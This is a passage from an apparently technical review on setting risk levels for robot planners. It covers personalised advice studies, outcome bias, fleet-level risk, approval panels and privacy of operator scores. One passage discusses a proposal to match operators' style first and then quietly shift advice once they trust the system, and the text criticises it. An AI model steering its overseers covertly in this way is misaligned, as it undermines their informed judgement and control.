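Feng and colleagues propose some measures for such comparisons in their survey of "tele-traversability", which is whether the operator and the robot both judge a piece of ground passable. The measures are definitions without results so far. One is the benefit of a personal model over a generic one:

benefit = (personal score − generic score) / size of the generic score

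Higher scores must mean better performance, so PATH-Net's path errors need a minus sign. For the aggressive driver, with the neutral setting as the generic model, the matched setting has a benefit of (−0.17 + 0.31)/0.31 = 0.45, and the conservative setting has a benefit of −0.97. Reporting only the first number would hide how much a wrong guess about the driver increases path error.

Another measure is agreement, defined as one minus the normalised difference between the two sets of judgements. It can be high for trivial reasons. Suppose an operator and a robot judge 100 patches of ground, 90 of which are obviously safe or obviously impassable. If they agree on all of those and on half of the other ten, their agreement is 95%, although they agree no more often than they would by chance on the patches that matter.

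The survey therefore also has a measure for borderline cases, which compares the thresholds at which the operator and the robot refuse:

alignment = 1 − (difference between the thresholds) / (chosen range), but never below 0

If the operator refuses slopes above 20 degrees, the robot refuses those above 25 degrees, and the chosen range is 30 degrees, the alignment is 0.83. Swapping the two limits would give the same alignment, so a designer should also record whether the operator or the robot is more cautious.

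None of these numbers measures safety, because an operator and a robot that agree perfectly can both misjudge a slope. Feng and colleagues also recommend measuring the results of working together, such as task efficiency, collisions and how often the operator intervenes.

### Whether drivers want a copy of themselves

PATH-Net's test assumes that the best advice for drivers is whatever they would have done themselves. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested that assumption with passengers in simulated self-driving cars. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile course, then in a later session rode through parts of it in four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers had changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that participants wouldn't recognise their own driving.

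Participants preferred a significantly more defensive driving style than their own. Nine of the 15 preferred someone else's style on at least one of the four driving tasks. Yet on each task, between 80% and 93% gave their top rating to the style they believed was closest to their own. Between 46% and 67% failed to identify their own driving on each task, compared with the 75% expected from guessing among four styles. The style they believed was theirs correlated at 0.86 with the one they preferred, but only at 0.40 with how they actually drove.

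There are reasons for caution about this result. The main test treats about 60 ratings as independent, although they came from 15 people. The preference for defensive driving was clear in only two of the tasks, and in another the average preferred style was slightly more aggressive than participants' own. Participants rated liking and similarity in the same interview, so some may have assumed that the ride they liked was their own. In a similar simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), drivers also misjudged their own style and rated it lower than a passive style.

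A remote operator isn't sitting in the vehicle, so they may not want a gentler ride. The more useful lesson for robotics is that people may want advice that differs from how they drive. Letting operators try several settings and pick one avoids having to infer their preference from their driving or ask them to describe themselves.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Air traffic control offers a closer parallel to supervisory control, because controllers aren't aboard the aircraft either. In Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, 16 professional controllers received advice on how to keep aircraft apart. According to Westin (2017), *Strategic Conformance*, the controllers first solved the same conflict between two aircraft four times without knowing it was a repeat. Later, they received seemingly automated advice that was either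 their own earlier solution or a colleague's different but also safe one.

Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than a colleague's, agreed with them more and responded to them faster. But they still rejected 61 of 256 exact replays of their own solutions (23.8%), according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, the web page of a follow-up project.

Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, tried to find out why. Nine trainees accepted 14 of 18 pieces of advice in their own style and 12 of 18 in a different one. That difference could easily be chance, and reliably detecting a real difference of that size would take about 250 pieces of advice of each kind. Five experienced controllers accepted 19 out of 20, whatever the style. Some participants said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, so a high acceptance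 rate doesn't prove that the advice suits the operator.

Some of the rejections occurred because the controllers themselves were inconsistent. Westin found that they were consistent in broad choices, such as whether one aircraft should pass in front of or behind another, but not in details such as the exact heading. Software that copies these details is therefore partly copying random variation.

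A larger study supports this. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues recorded 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden as each solved 36 conflicts. Even this was too little data for a machine-learning model of each controller, so they built personal models by looking for patterns in each controller's solutions. The controllers then received advice from their personal model, a model of the whole group, or an algorithm that ignored their preferences and looked for the best solution.

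Controllers agreed most with the algorithm in one Italian scenario, where they even rated its solutions as more like their own than their personal models' solutions. They agreed least with it in one Swedish scenario.

The distance the algorithm kept between aircraft may explain much of this. It aimed for 6.6 nautical miles in that Italian scenario and 10.5 in the Swedish one. Westin and colleagues split the controllers in half by how similar their usual distance was to the algorithm's, and the more similar half generally responded better to its advice. In the second Italian scenario, with a full explanation on screen, that half typically left the advised distance unchanged, while the other half typically changed it by 2.57 nautical miles.

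Most of the benefit of personalisation may come from a single number, the safety margin. Westin and colleagues suggest letting air traffic controllers adjust such a number while an algorithm optimises the rest. With a robot, the operator could choose the clearance from obstacles, and the planner could find the fastest route that keeps that distance. This needs much less data than copying the operator's whole style, and the operator can check the result by measuring the clearance.

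Personalisation makes handovers harder. Controllers who take over traffic from a colleague have to understand what the colleague was doing and why, which is easier if everyone works in the same way. Rescue teams that change operators mid-mission have the same problem. Either the setting changes with the operator, and the robot starts behaving differently, or the new operator has to work with a setting fitted to someone else's attitude to risk.

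Westin warns that matching can also increase people's trust in software regardless of how well it performs. Westin, Borst and Hilburn suggest using this effect by matching the operator's style at first, then gradually moving towards better solutions once the operator trusts the system. This might work as training if operators know about it, but otherwise it is open to the same objection as wording a message to get operators to agree.

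### Trust in cautious and risky robots

Designers can instead give every operator the same robot, with a risk profile that most people trust. Bridgwater, Giuliani and colleagues (2020), in *Examining profiles for robotic risk assessment*, had 40 people supervise a robot in a virtual nuclear site. The robot was risk-averse, risk-neutral, risk-seeking or designed to assess risk as people do. Participants could question its decisions, then accept or change them, and their pay depended on performance.

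People trusted the risk-seeking robot significantly less than each of the other three, and trust in those three did not differ significantly. Bridgwater and colleagues conclude that engineers should avoid risk-seeking robots but can otherwise pick whichever profile suits the job. If the estimate of an operator's risk attitude is uncertain, a planner somewhere between neutral and cautious therefore seems unlikely to lose people's trust. But with 40 participants, the study could have missed smaller differences. It also compared only average trust in each profile and did not test whether people trust a robot more when its attitude matches their own.

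To test whether matching helps its own operators, a team can combine these designs. Each operator works with four settings in random order, without knowing which is which: the one estimated for them, the team's common setting, a colleague's setting, and one a step more cautious than their own. If operators do no better with their own settings than with the common one, the team can stop measuring individuals.

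### Advice or control

In their second study, Crandall and colleagues had twelve people work without recommendations, with a model's recommended robots highlighted, and with software that followed the model and chose the next robot. Scores didn't differ significantly across the three conditions. When the software chose, people followed the model more than 95% of the time but spent about 1.6 seconds longer on each robot than when they chose without recommendations. One likely reason is that they first had to work out what the robot was doing.

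They also rated their workload lowest in this version, yet eight of the twelve liked it least. Eight liked the highlighting most because it drew their attention to robots they might otherwise have missed, even though many thought the recommendations were poor. Crandall and colleagues conclude that such models should guide operators' attention and not dictate it. Their model was about attention, but the same reasoning applies to risk attitude. A more sensitive mouse wheel was enough to make the model's forecasts wrong, and an operator who is free to ignore advice can compensate when a similar change does the same.

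Software can also support a risky decision without estimating the operator's attitude. Long, Long and colleagues (2018) propose this for robots that dismantle old nuclear plants. Their software calculates a risk index for each way of doing a task and leaves the choice to an operator, who can weigh how bad a failure would be.

In a simulation, a humanoid robot had to move a book with its left arm, with its right arm, or by passing it from one hand to the other. Passing the book between hands took an extra movement but had the lowest risk index for both collisions and falls. It succeeded in all ten trials, while each single-arm method led to both collisions and falls. With only ten trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about one in four, and the study didn't test whether operators make better decisions with the index.

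When the operator has time to compare options, showing the risks is safer because it doesn't rely on an estimate of the operator's risk attitude, which could be wrong. The estimate is more useful when there are too many options to show, such as the thousands of possible routes across a hillside.

### Rules for the design

Limits that protect the robot and the people around it should be separate from the operator's risk preference. A high cost cannot serve as a limit because a planner that adds up costs can trade it against distance. Suppose the direct route crosses seven ordinary cells at 0.1 each and three dangerous cells at the maximum cost of 1, for a total of 3.7. A detour over 40 ordinary cells costs 4.0, so the planner sends the robot across the dangerous ground. Meng and colleagues describe their speed map as recommended limits, not "absolute safety boundaries", and their planner penalises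 speeding but does not forbid it.

The software should discard every route that breaks a fixed limit on slope, clearance or speed before using the operator's estimated risk preference to choose among the rest. If no route remains, the robot should stop and request instructions from the operator. The minimum clearance has to allow for errors in the robot's estimated position. If that estimate can be off by 20 centimetres, a robot keeping PATH-Net's aggressive clearance of 18 centimetres could hit an obstacle.

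Operators should be able to see the current setting in terms they can picture. "Keeps about 35 centimetres from obstacles and drives at about 0.7 metres per second" is clearer than "neutral" or "ρ = 0". The display should also show the route that the next setting up or down would produce, and how much longer it would take. The designer can test the display with another measure that Feng and colleagues propose, the share of cases in which operators correctly interpret information from the robot.

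Clearer displays may lead to more disagreement. In the air traffic study by Westin and colleagues, controllers who preferred a different distance between aircraft tended to be less willing to accept advice when it came with more explanation. That is no reason to hide the information, since those controllers could see that the advice didn't suit them. The control for rejecting advice should be just as easy to see, since some participants in Crandall and colleagues' study said they would have turned off recommendations if they had remembered how.

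When the estimate is uncertain, the software should use the team's common setting. PATH-Net's errors suggest switching to a personal setting only if it is at least 70% likely to be right, and the threshold should be higher if a wrong setting could damage the robot. Changing the setting gradually is safer than jumping from one group's setting to another's. In PATH-Net, one extra point on the questionnaire can move a driver from neutral to aggressive and cut the clearance from 35 to 18 centimetres, although the software could produce an intermediate setting.

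A very cautious default may make a robot too slow in an emergency. At PATH-Net's conservative setting, every 100 metres takes almost a minute and a half longer than at the neutral one, which may be too long if the robot is heading to a fire. Caution does have benefits, since Basu and colleagues' passengers preferred defensive driving and people lose trust in a risk-seeking robot. Someone with the authority to do so should approve the default level for an autonomous planner, and it shouldn't depend on who is on shift.

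The software should log each recommendation with the setting and fixed limits in force, the main alternatives, the operator's decision and the result. It should also record software and equipment versions, so that a change like the new mouse wheel isn't mistaken for a change in the operator. Acceptance alone is a poor sign of agreement, as the experienced air traffic controllers showed, and Bridgwater and colleagues found that how much people question a robot doesn't accurately measure their trust in it. It is therefore worth occasionally asking operators after a mission whether they would have chosen the same route.

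## Deciding and approving the risk level

We can know how cautious an operator is without knowing how cautious a robot should be. Vilisov proposes copying an effective operator's risk level into software once experts are satisfied with the results, but every step of this process can go wrong.

### Good results and good decisions

Suppose that ten operators always hold the robot back for a sure 4 and ten others always send it. Sending yields 0, 4, 7 or 10 with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, an average of 3.6, so it is slightly worse than holding. After ten decisions, each operator who held has 40. Each operator who sent has about a one-in-three chance of having more than 40, so there is a 98% chance that at least one of the ten does. A manager who copies the operator with the best results will therefore almost certainly copy a risk taker, even though holding was better on average.

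People also judge single decisions by how they turned out, a tendency known as outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested it with medical decisions and gambles. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated one of their experiments with 692 people online. Participants read about a man with a heart condition who could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. Either he or his physician decided to go ahead. Participants rated the decision from −3 to 3, and the average was 1.78 when they were told the operation succeeded and 0.68 when they were told it failed.

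The gap was wider when the physician had decided (1.81 against 0.45) than when the patient had (1.76 against 0.90). Robot operators resemble the physician, since they mostly take risks on behalf of others. Even the 44 people who said that outcomes shouldn't count gave higher ratings after a success (1.71 against 0.96), although the size of the effect is uncertain in such a small group.

Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from outcome bias. In *All's Well That Ends Well?*, Paz Goncalves Martins, Köbrich and colleagues (2023) asked 60 instrument-rated pilots to assess weather-related decisions by hypothetical colleagues. When the flight ended well, the pilots rated the same decisions as better and less risky, and thought they would have been more likely to make them. *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* (Dolan, 2024) describes one of the four scenarios, in which a crew landed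 in freezing rain without a report on braking conditions and the aircraft either stopped safely or overran the runway. Pilots with more than 2,000 hours in command showed the bias just as novices did. These were survey answers rather than reviews of real flights, but there is no obvious reason to expect a panel of experienced robot operators to do better.

The simplest way to keep results from biasing reviewers is to have them grade each decision before they learn its result. Results are still needed, because results from a few hundred missions show whether the assumed probabilities were right. A single failure at a site with a known 30% chance of failure shows almost nothing.

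### The experts' own caution

Reviewers' own attitudes to risk still affect their judgements when the results are hidden. In the robot's original choice, an expert with a caution weight λ of 0.5 would send the robot, while one with a λ of 0.7 would hold it back. If both review an operator who held it back, the first will think the operator was too cautious and the second will approve, even though they agree on every fact about the site. The second expert's approval shows mainly that the expert and the operator are equally cautious.

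This matters most when the experts and the operator come from the same background. A panel of retired operators from the same unit may unanimously approve the unit's habits, but their agreement would be weak evidence that the habits are good.

A risk level approved for one kind of site may also be unsuitable for another. Suppose experts approve a λ of 0.7 after seeing it keep robots away from sites where three in ten missions fail. At a new site, the robot has a 99% chance of earning 10 and a 1% chance of earning nothing. The average is 9.9, but the Hurwicz score is 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the software still prefers the sure 4. The experts who approved the setting probably didn't want this. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) avoids this failure, but approval of a CVaR share for lost robots doesn't cover injuries to people. Vilisov limits the copied level to similar situations without defining "similar",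 so whoever approves a level has to define it.

### One mission and a thousand

Setting a risk level also raises the question of whose decision the software is making. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma, 2022) treats artificial agents as "moral proxies", which act on behalf of people because the artificial agents can't bear responsibility themselves. Some could be proxies for "low-level" agents, such as an individual user or the kind of worker the machine replaces, and others for "high-level" agents, such as designers and regulators, who control many machines at once. Thoma argues that the two groups can reasonably want different attitudes to risk.

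In Thoma's example, an automated rescue centre can send its team to one accident and save one person for certain, or to another with a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma expects many human coordinators to choose the first, and finds this neither irrational nor immoral. A designer, however, may have to fix the choice for 100 such cases. Always taking the certain option saves 100 people, while always taking the gamble saves 150 on average, with a probability below 0.5% of saving fewer than 100. The caution that seemed reasonable in one case is then hard for the designer to defend.

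The same happens with the robot's original choice between a sure 4 and a gamble that averages 4.3 but has a 30% chance of earning nothing. The gamble's standard deviation (how widely results spread around the average) is 3.3.

| Independent missions | Total from always holding | Average total from always sending | Chance that sending yields less than holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.3 | 30% |
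| 10 | 40 | 43 | 37% |
| 100 | 400 | 430 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,300 | 0.2% |

The standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of missions. Over 1,000 missions it is 3.3 × √1,000, or about 105, so the guaranteed total of 4,000 from holding is almost three standard deviations below the average total from sending. A manufacturer that sets every robot to hold gives up about 300 units on average to avoid a very unlikely shortfall.

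The table also shows that high-level and low-level are matters of degree. If a rescue team faces this choice only ten times a year, good and bad outcomes are unlikely to average out, so its leader can reasonably be cautious. Whoever approves a setting therefore needs to know how many decisions it will apply to.

High-level agents needn't be indifferent to risk. An organisation could consider only the worst 10% of possible totals over 1,000 missions. These average about 4,116, which is still more than 4,000, so it would send the robot every time. If it applied the same rule to each mission separately, it would keep the robot outside every time. An organisation that is cautious about its yearly total should therefore not apply the same caution unchanged to every decision.

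### Linked failures and injured people

Thoma's argument depends on the cases being independent, but robots in a fleet share software, sensors and suppliers. If one fault makes every robot fail in smoke, 1,000 missions in smoke are closer to a single large gamble. With a correlation of just 0.01 between the results of any two missions, the chance that sending the robots yields less than holding them back rises from 0.2% to about 19% (assuming the total still follows a bell curve). More missions would hardly reduce that chance, because the shared part of the risk doesn't average out. The organisation that looks at the worst 10% of totals would now hold the robots back, since those totals average only about 3,690.

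The calculation also changes if a zero means an injured person rather than a wasted trip. Always sending the robot would then injure about 300 people over 1,000 missions. Scoring an injury at −1 instead of 0 is enough to cancel the advantage of sending, because 4.3 − 0.3 × 1 = 4.0, and most people would score it far lower. Holding back can hurt people too, if the fire spreads while the robot waits, and the value of 4 for holding back has to include that harm.

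Totals also don't show who bears the risk. In another of Thoma's examples, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing a person stumbling at the roadside, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Across 100,000 such cases, changing lanes kills 200 people on average instead of 300, but it moves the danger from the pedestrian to the people in the other car. Thoma deliberately sets aside the fair distribution of risk, but anyone setting the risk level for a robot team has to consider it. If the robots always pass through the same workshop, the same few workers face the danger on every mission, however low the fleet's average risk is.

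### Whose attitude should count

In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) ask a similar question about AI agents that carry out tasks such as booking travel or investing money with little supervision. They describe two models, the first of which is a proxy agent that copies its user's attitude to risk. The second is an off-the-shelf tool whose attitude to risk is fixed or restricted by the developer, and the user chooses among tools with known track records. They compare the second model to a retirement plan that offers conservative, moderate and aggressive portfolios, none of them made up entirely of stocks.

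Which model fits depends partly on why risk attitudes matter. They may be only a means of getting what a person wants, or people may care about them for their own sake. The second view favours proxies. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious saver whose adviser makes an extremely risky bet with the savings and happens to win. A saver who cares only about money has lost nothing, but one who also objects to anyone gambling with their savings has reason to object to the bet whatever its result.

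The case for a proxy is strong when users risk their own money or time, but much weaker for a robot operator, who sits at a safe distance and risks the employer's machine and other people's safety. Operators are more like the doctors Clatterbuck and colleagues mention, who have some leeway to follow their own judgement and needn't order every test an anxious patient wants. That supports giving operators room to decide live cases as they see fit, but not copying one operator's attitude into a planner that will run on everyone's shifts.

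Operators still deserve a say in the risk level. Thoma points out that users are often closer to the harm than designers are, because they may watch it happen, live with the memory and feel responsible for a setting they didn't choose.

The employer pays for the robots, so it has the best claim to decide how many it is willing to lose, but it has a weaker claim to decide how much danger nearby workers or residents should accept. Those people's own attitudes to risk matter most, but they will differ and are often unknown. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss the philosopher Lara Buchak's principle that when you don't know someone's attitude, you should choose as if they had the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Buchak's example is a carpool driver who finds that the back seat belts don't work. The driver can have them repaired and arrive late without asking anyone, but needs the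 passengers' permission to drive without them.

Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this counts the harm of a bad outcome but not the harm of missing a good one. They see no reason why losing future income, as the client of an overcautious financial planner does, should matter much less than losing savings. The objection is even stronger in a rescue, because a choice that is cautious about the robot, such as keeping it outside, may be reckless about someone trapped inside. The team can apply the principle only after listing who could lose from each option.

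A reasonable division is for the employer to set the risk to equipment, for representatives of the people exposed to have a decisive say on the risk of injury, and for operators to choose within those limits when they make decisions live. This resembles what Clatterbuck and colleagues call deference with guardrails, in which the software follows the user's attitude unless that attitude is unreasonable. They do not define "unreasonable" in general, because it depends on the stakes and the setting.

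The two works differ over blame. Clatterbuck and colleagues think that users and developers often share responsibility, in proportions that depend on who supervises the machine. In their example, a car's occupant who has instructions to watch the road and take over may be accountable for a crash. If the manufacturer monitors the car and the passenger can't intervene, the company is at least partly responsible. Thoma doubts that responsibility can be shared so easily when a setting makes sense only from the operator's position or only from the designer's. It seems unfair to blame an operator because a fleet-wide setting saved nobody at one site, or to blame a designer for the extra losses caused by operators' preferred caution. For robots, the practical answer is to assign responsibility by decision. An operator who approves each departure is responsible for that choice, and whoever approved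 the planner's setting is responsible for what the planner does by itself.

### How existing rules approve risk

Organisations have long had procedures for accepting risk, and none of the three compared here starts from an operator's attitude. The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, sorts risks into high, serious, medium and low. NDIA (2015), a set of slides from a defence industry conference, quotes a January 2015 Defense Department instruction that set out who had to accept each risk before anyone exposed people, equipment or the environment to the hazard. A service's top acquisition official accepted high risks, a program executive officer accepted serious ones, and the program manager accepted the rest.

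According to AcqNotes' *Element 7 accept risk and document*, the standard also requires a user representative to agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. If accident reports or user feedback later show that a risk is higher or lower than people thought, someone has to accept the revised risk. These provisions deal with the size of the risk and the rank of the person who accepts it, and don't mention how cautious operators are.

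The latest version is the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (September 2023). A supplement by the Department of the Air Force (2026) still referred to it in May 2026. Its future is uncertain, though, because slides from 2024, also hosted by NDIA, describe a working group that was to recommend revising it, replacing parts of it or cancelling it.

European aviation authorities use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) for drones, under EU rules that have applied since 31 December 2020. It covers flights too risky for the simplest category of drone use. The organisation planning the flight rates the risk on the ground and the risk of meeting other aircraft. The ground rating depends mainly on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. Together, the two ratings give a level from I to VI. Higher levels require stronger evidence that the organisation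 meets a list of safety objectives, including crew training and fitness for duty. The national aviation authority then grants or refuses permission. The pilot's attitude to risk doesn't affect either rating.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing what setting is acceptable. For AI systems it classes as high-risk, Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risks until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable", but it sets no numerical threshold. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override it and stop it. It also names one human tendency, automation bias, which is relying too much on a machine's output. This is an attitude towards the software rather than towards risk, but it can affect whether an operator challenges a bad setting.

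An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, and not every civilian robot will count as high-risk.

A robot team can borrow four practices from these schemes: naming a person who accepts the risk, getting users' formal agreement, requiring more evidence when the danger is greater, and deciding again when field data change the risk assessment. The team has to work out for itself how to turn an operator's risk attitude into a planner setting.

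### Keeping scores from being used against staff

An employer that has measured its operators' caution will be tempted to use the scores for other purposes. In *Why don't we just choose less risky people?*, an opinion piece about hazardous industries, the safety consultant Robinson (2023) argues against selecting staff by risk profile. Robinson describes a technician with a jammed valve gearbox. Staff have reported the fault repeatedly, managers have said there is no money, and the plant will close if production stops. A personality test would explain very little of a decision by the technician to unbolt the gearbox and turn the valve with a wrench.

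Labelling an operator as a risk-taker can itself do harm. Robinson warns that after an incident, a team leader may blame a "known risk-taker" and stop looking for the conditions that made the decision seem sensible. A control-room operator with the same label might overcorrect and hesitate while the plant goes out of control. Robinson offers arguments and examples rather than data, but the measured unreliability of risk tests is another reason for caution about such labels.

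In the EU, a risk-attitude score linked to a named operator is personal data, so the operator can ask to see it and the employer can't freely reuse it for an unrelated purpose. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that allocate work according to people's behaviour or personal traits, or that monitor and evaluate their performance. Software that assigns dangerous missions to "bold" operators could therefore fall under the Act even if the robot's planner doesn't.

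It is safest for the person who runs the measurements to keep the names and give everyone else only pooled results. If the software needs an individual setting, it can store the setting without the answers behind it. Operators should be able to see their own estimate, correct mistakes in the record and switch to the team's common setting without giving a reason. Promotion boards, disciplinary hearings and accident investigators should have no access to the scores, though investigators can still examine what setting the robot used and who approved it. A team that can't guarantee this separation should measure volunteers anonymously and use a single team estimate, since operators who fear for their jobs have good reason to fake their answers.

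### An approval procedure

A panel of five is enough for most teams: the manager accountable for the risk, an experienced operator from another unit, an engineer who knows the robot's failure data, a safety specialist from outside the project, and a representative of the people the robot could endanger or fail to help. At an industrial site, that representative could be a worker there. The person who measured the operators' risk attitudes presents the estimate but doesn't vote. The robot's supplier doesn't vote either.

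The panel should refuse to start without an estimate that has passed repeatability and prediction checks, and a list of the limits that no setting can override. It also needs simulated results for the proposed setting, at least one bolder setting and at least one more cautious one. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that a developer who never tests how different risk attitudes perform may be negligent. The simulations should cover the number of missions planned for the period, run once with independent failures and once with a shared fault, and the results should list injuries separately from lost robots and unfinished work.

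**Judging past decisions.** Panel members first take the same choice test as the operators, to record how cautious they are. Each member then privately grades about 20 past decisions, using only what the operator knew at the time. Aiyer and colleagues cite earlier research in which drawing attention to a decision-maker's intentions before the evaluation reduced outcome bias, so the file should include the operator's reasons. After grading, the panel learns how each decision turned out, and members can change a grade only if they write down what the result revealed about the odds.

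When panel members prefer different settings, the panel shouldn't average them. If one member favours a λ of 0.5 and another 0.7, the average is 0.6, where sending and holding tie in the original choice, so averaging doesn't decide between them. The record should show whether members disagree about the chance of failure, how bad a loss would be or how much risk to accept. More testing can resolve a disagreement about the chance of failure. The responsible manager has to decide the other two and give reasons. A setting that adds to the risk of injury also needs the agreement of the representative of the people exposed. Dissenting opinions stay attached to the approval so that the next panel will find them.

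**Limits.** An approval for "λ = 0.7" or "moderate risk" is too vague to check. It should state:

- the formula and what its parameter means
- the resulting behaviour in physical terms, such as clearance, speed and the chance of success at which the robot goes in
- the robot, software version and type of site, and who may be nearby
- whether the setting governs advice or the robot's own decisions
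- the maximum number of missions and an expiry date, no more than a year away

**Triggers for a new approval.** Any injury, any sign that several failures had the same cause, and any change to the robot, its sensors, its tasks or the people near it should suspend the approval until the panel has met again. The panel should also set a numerical trigger in advance, so that nobody has to judge afterwards whether there have been too many failures. If it assumed a 30% chance of failure, it should expect about 15 failures in 50 missions. Meeting at 22 or more failures would give a false alarm about 2.5% of the time if the true rate is still 30%. It would also miss a rise in the true rate to 45% about four times in ten, so the panel should keep counting after the first 50 missions. The panel should also meet if there are far fewer failures than expected, because the approved setting may be keeping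 robots outside when they could be putting out fires.
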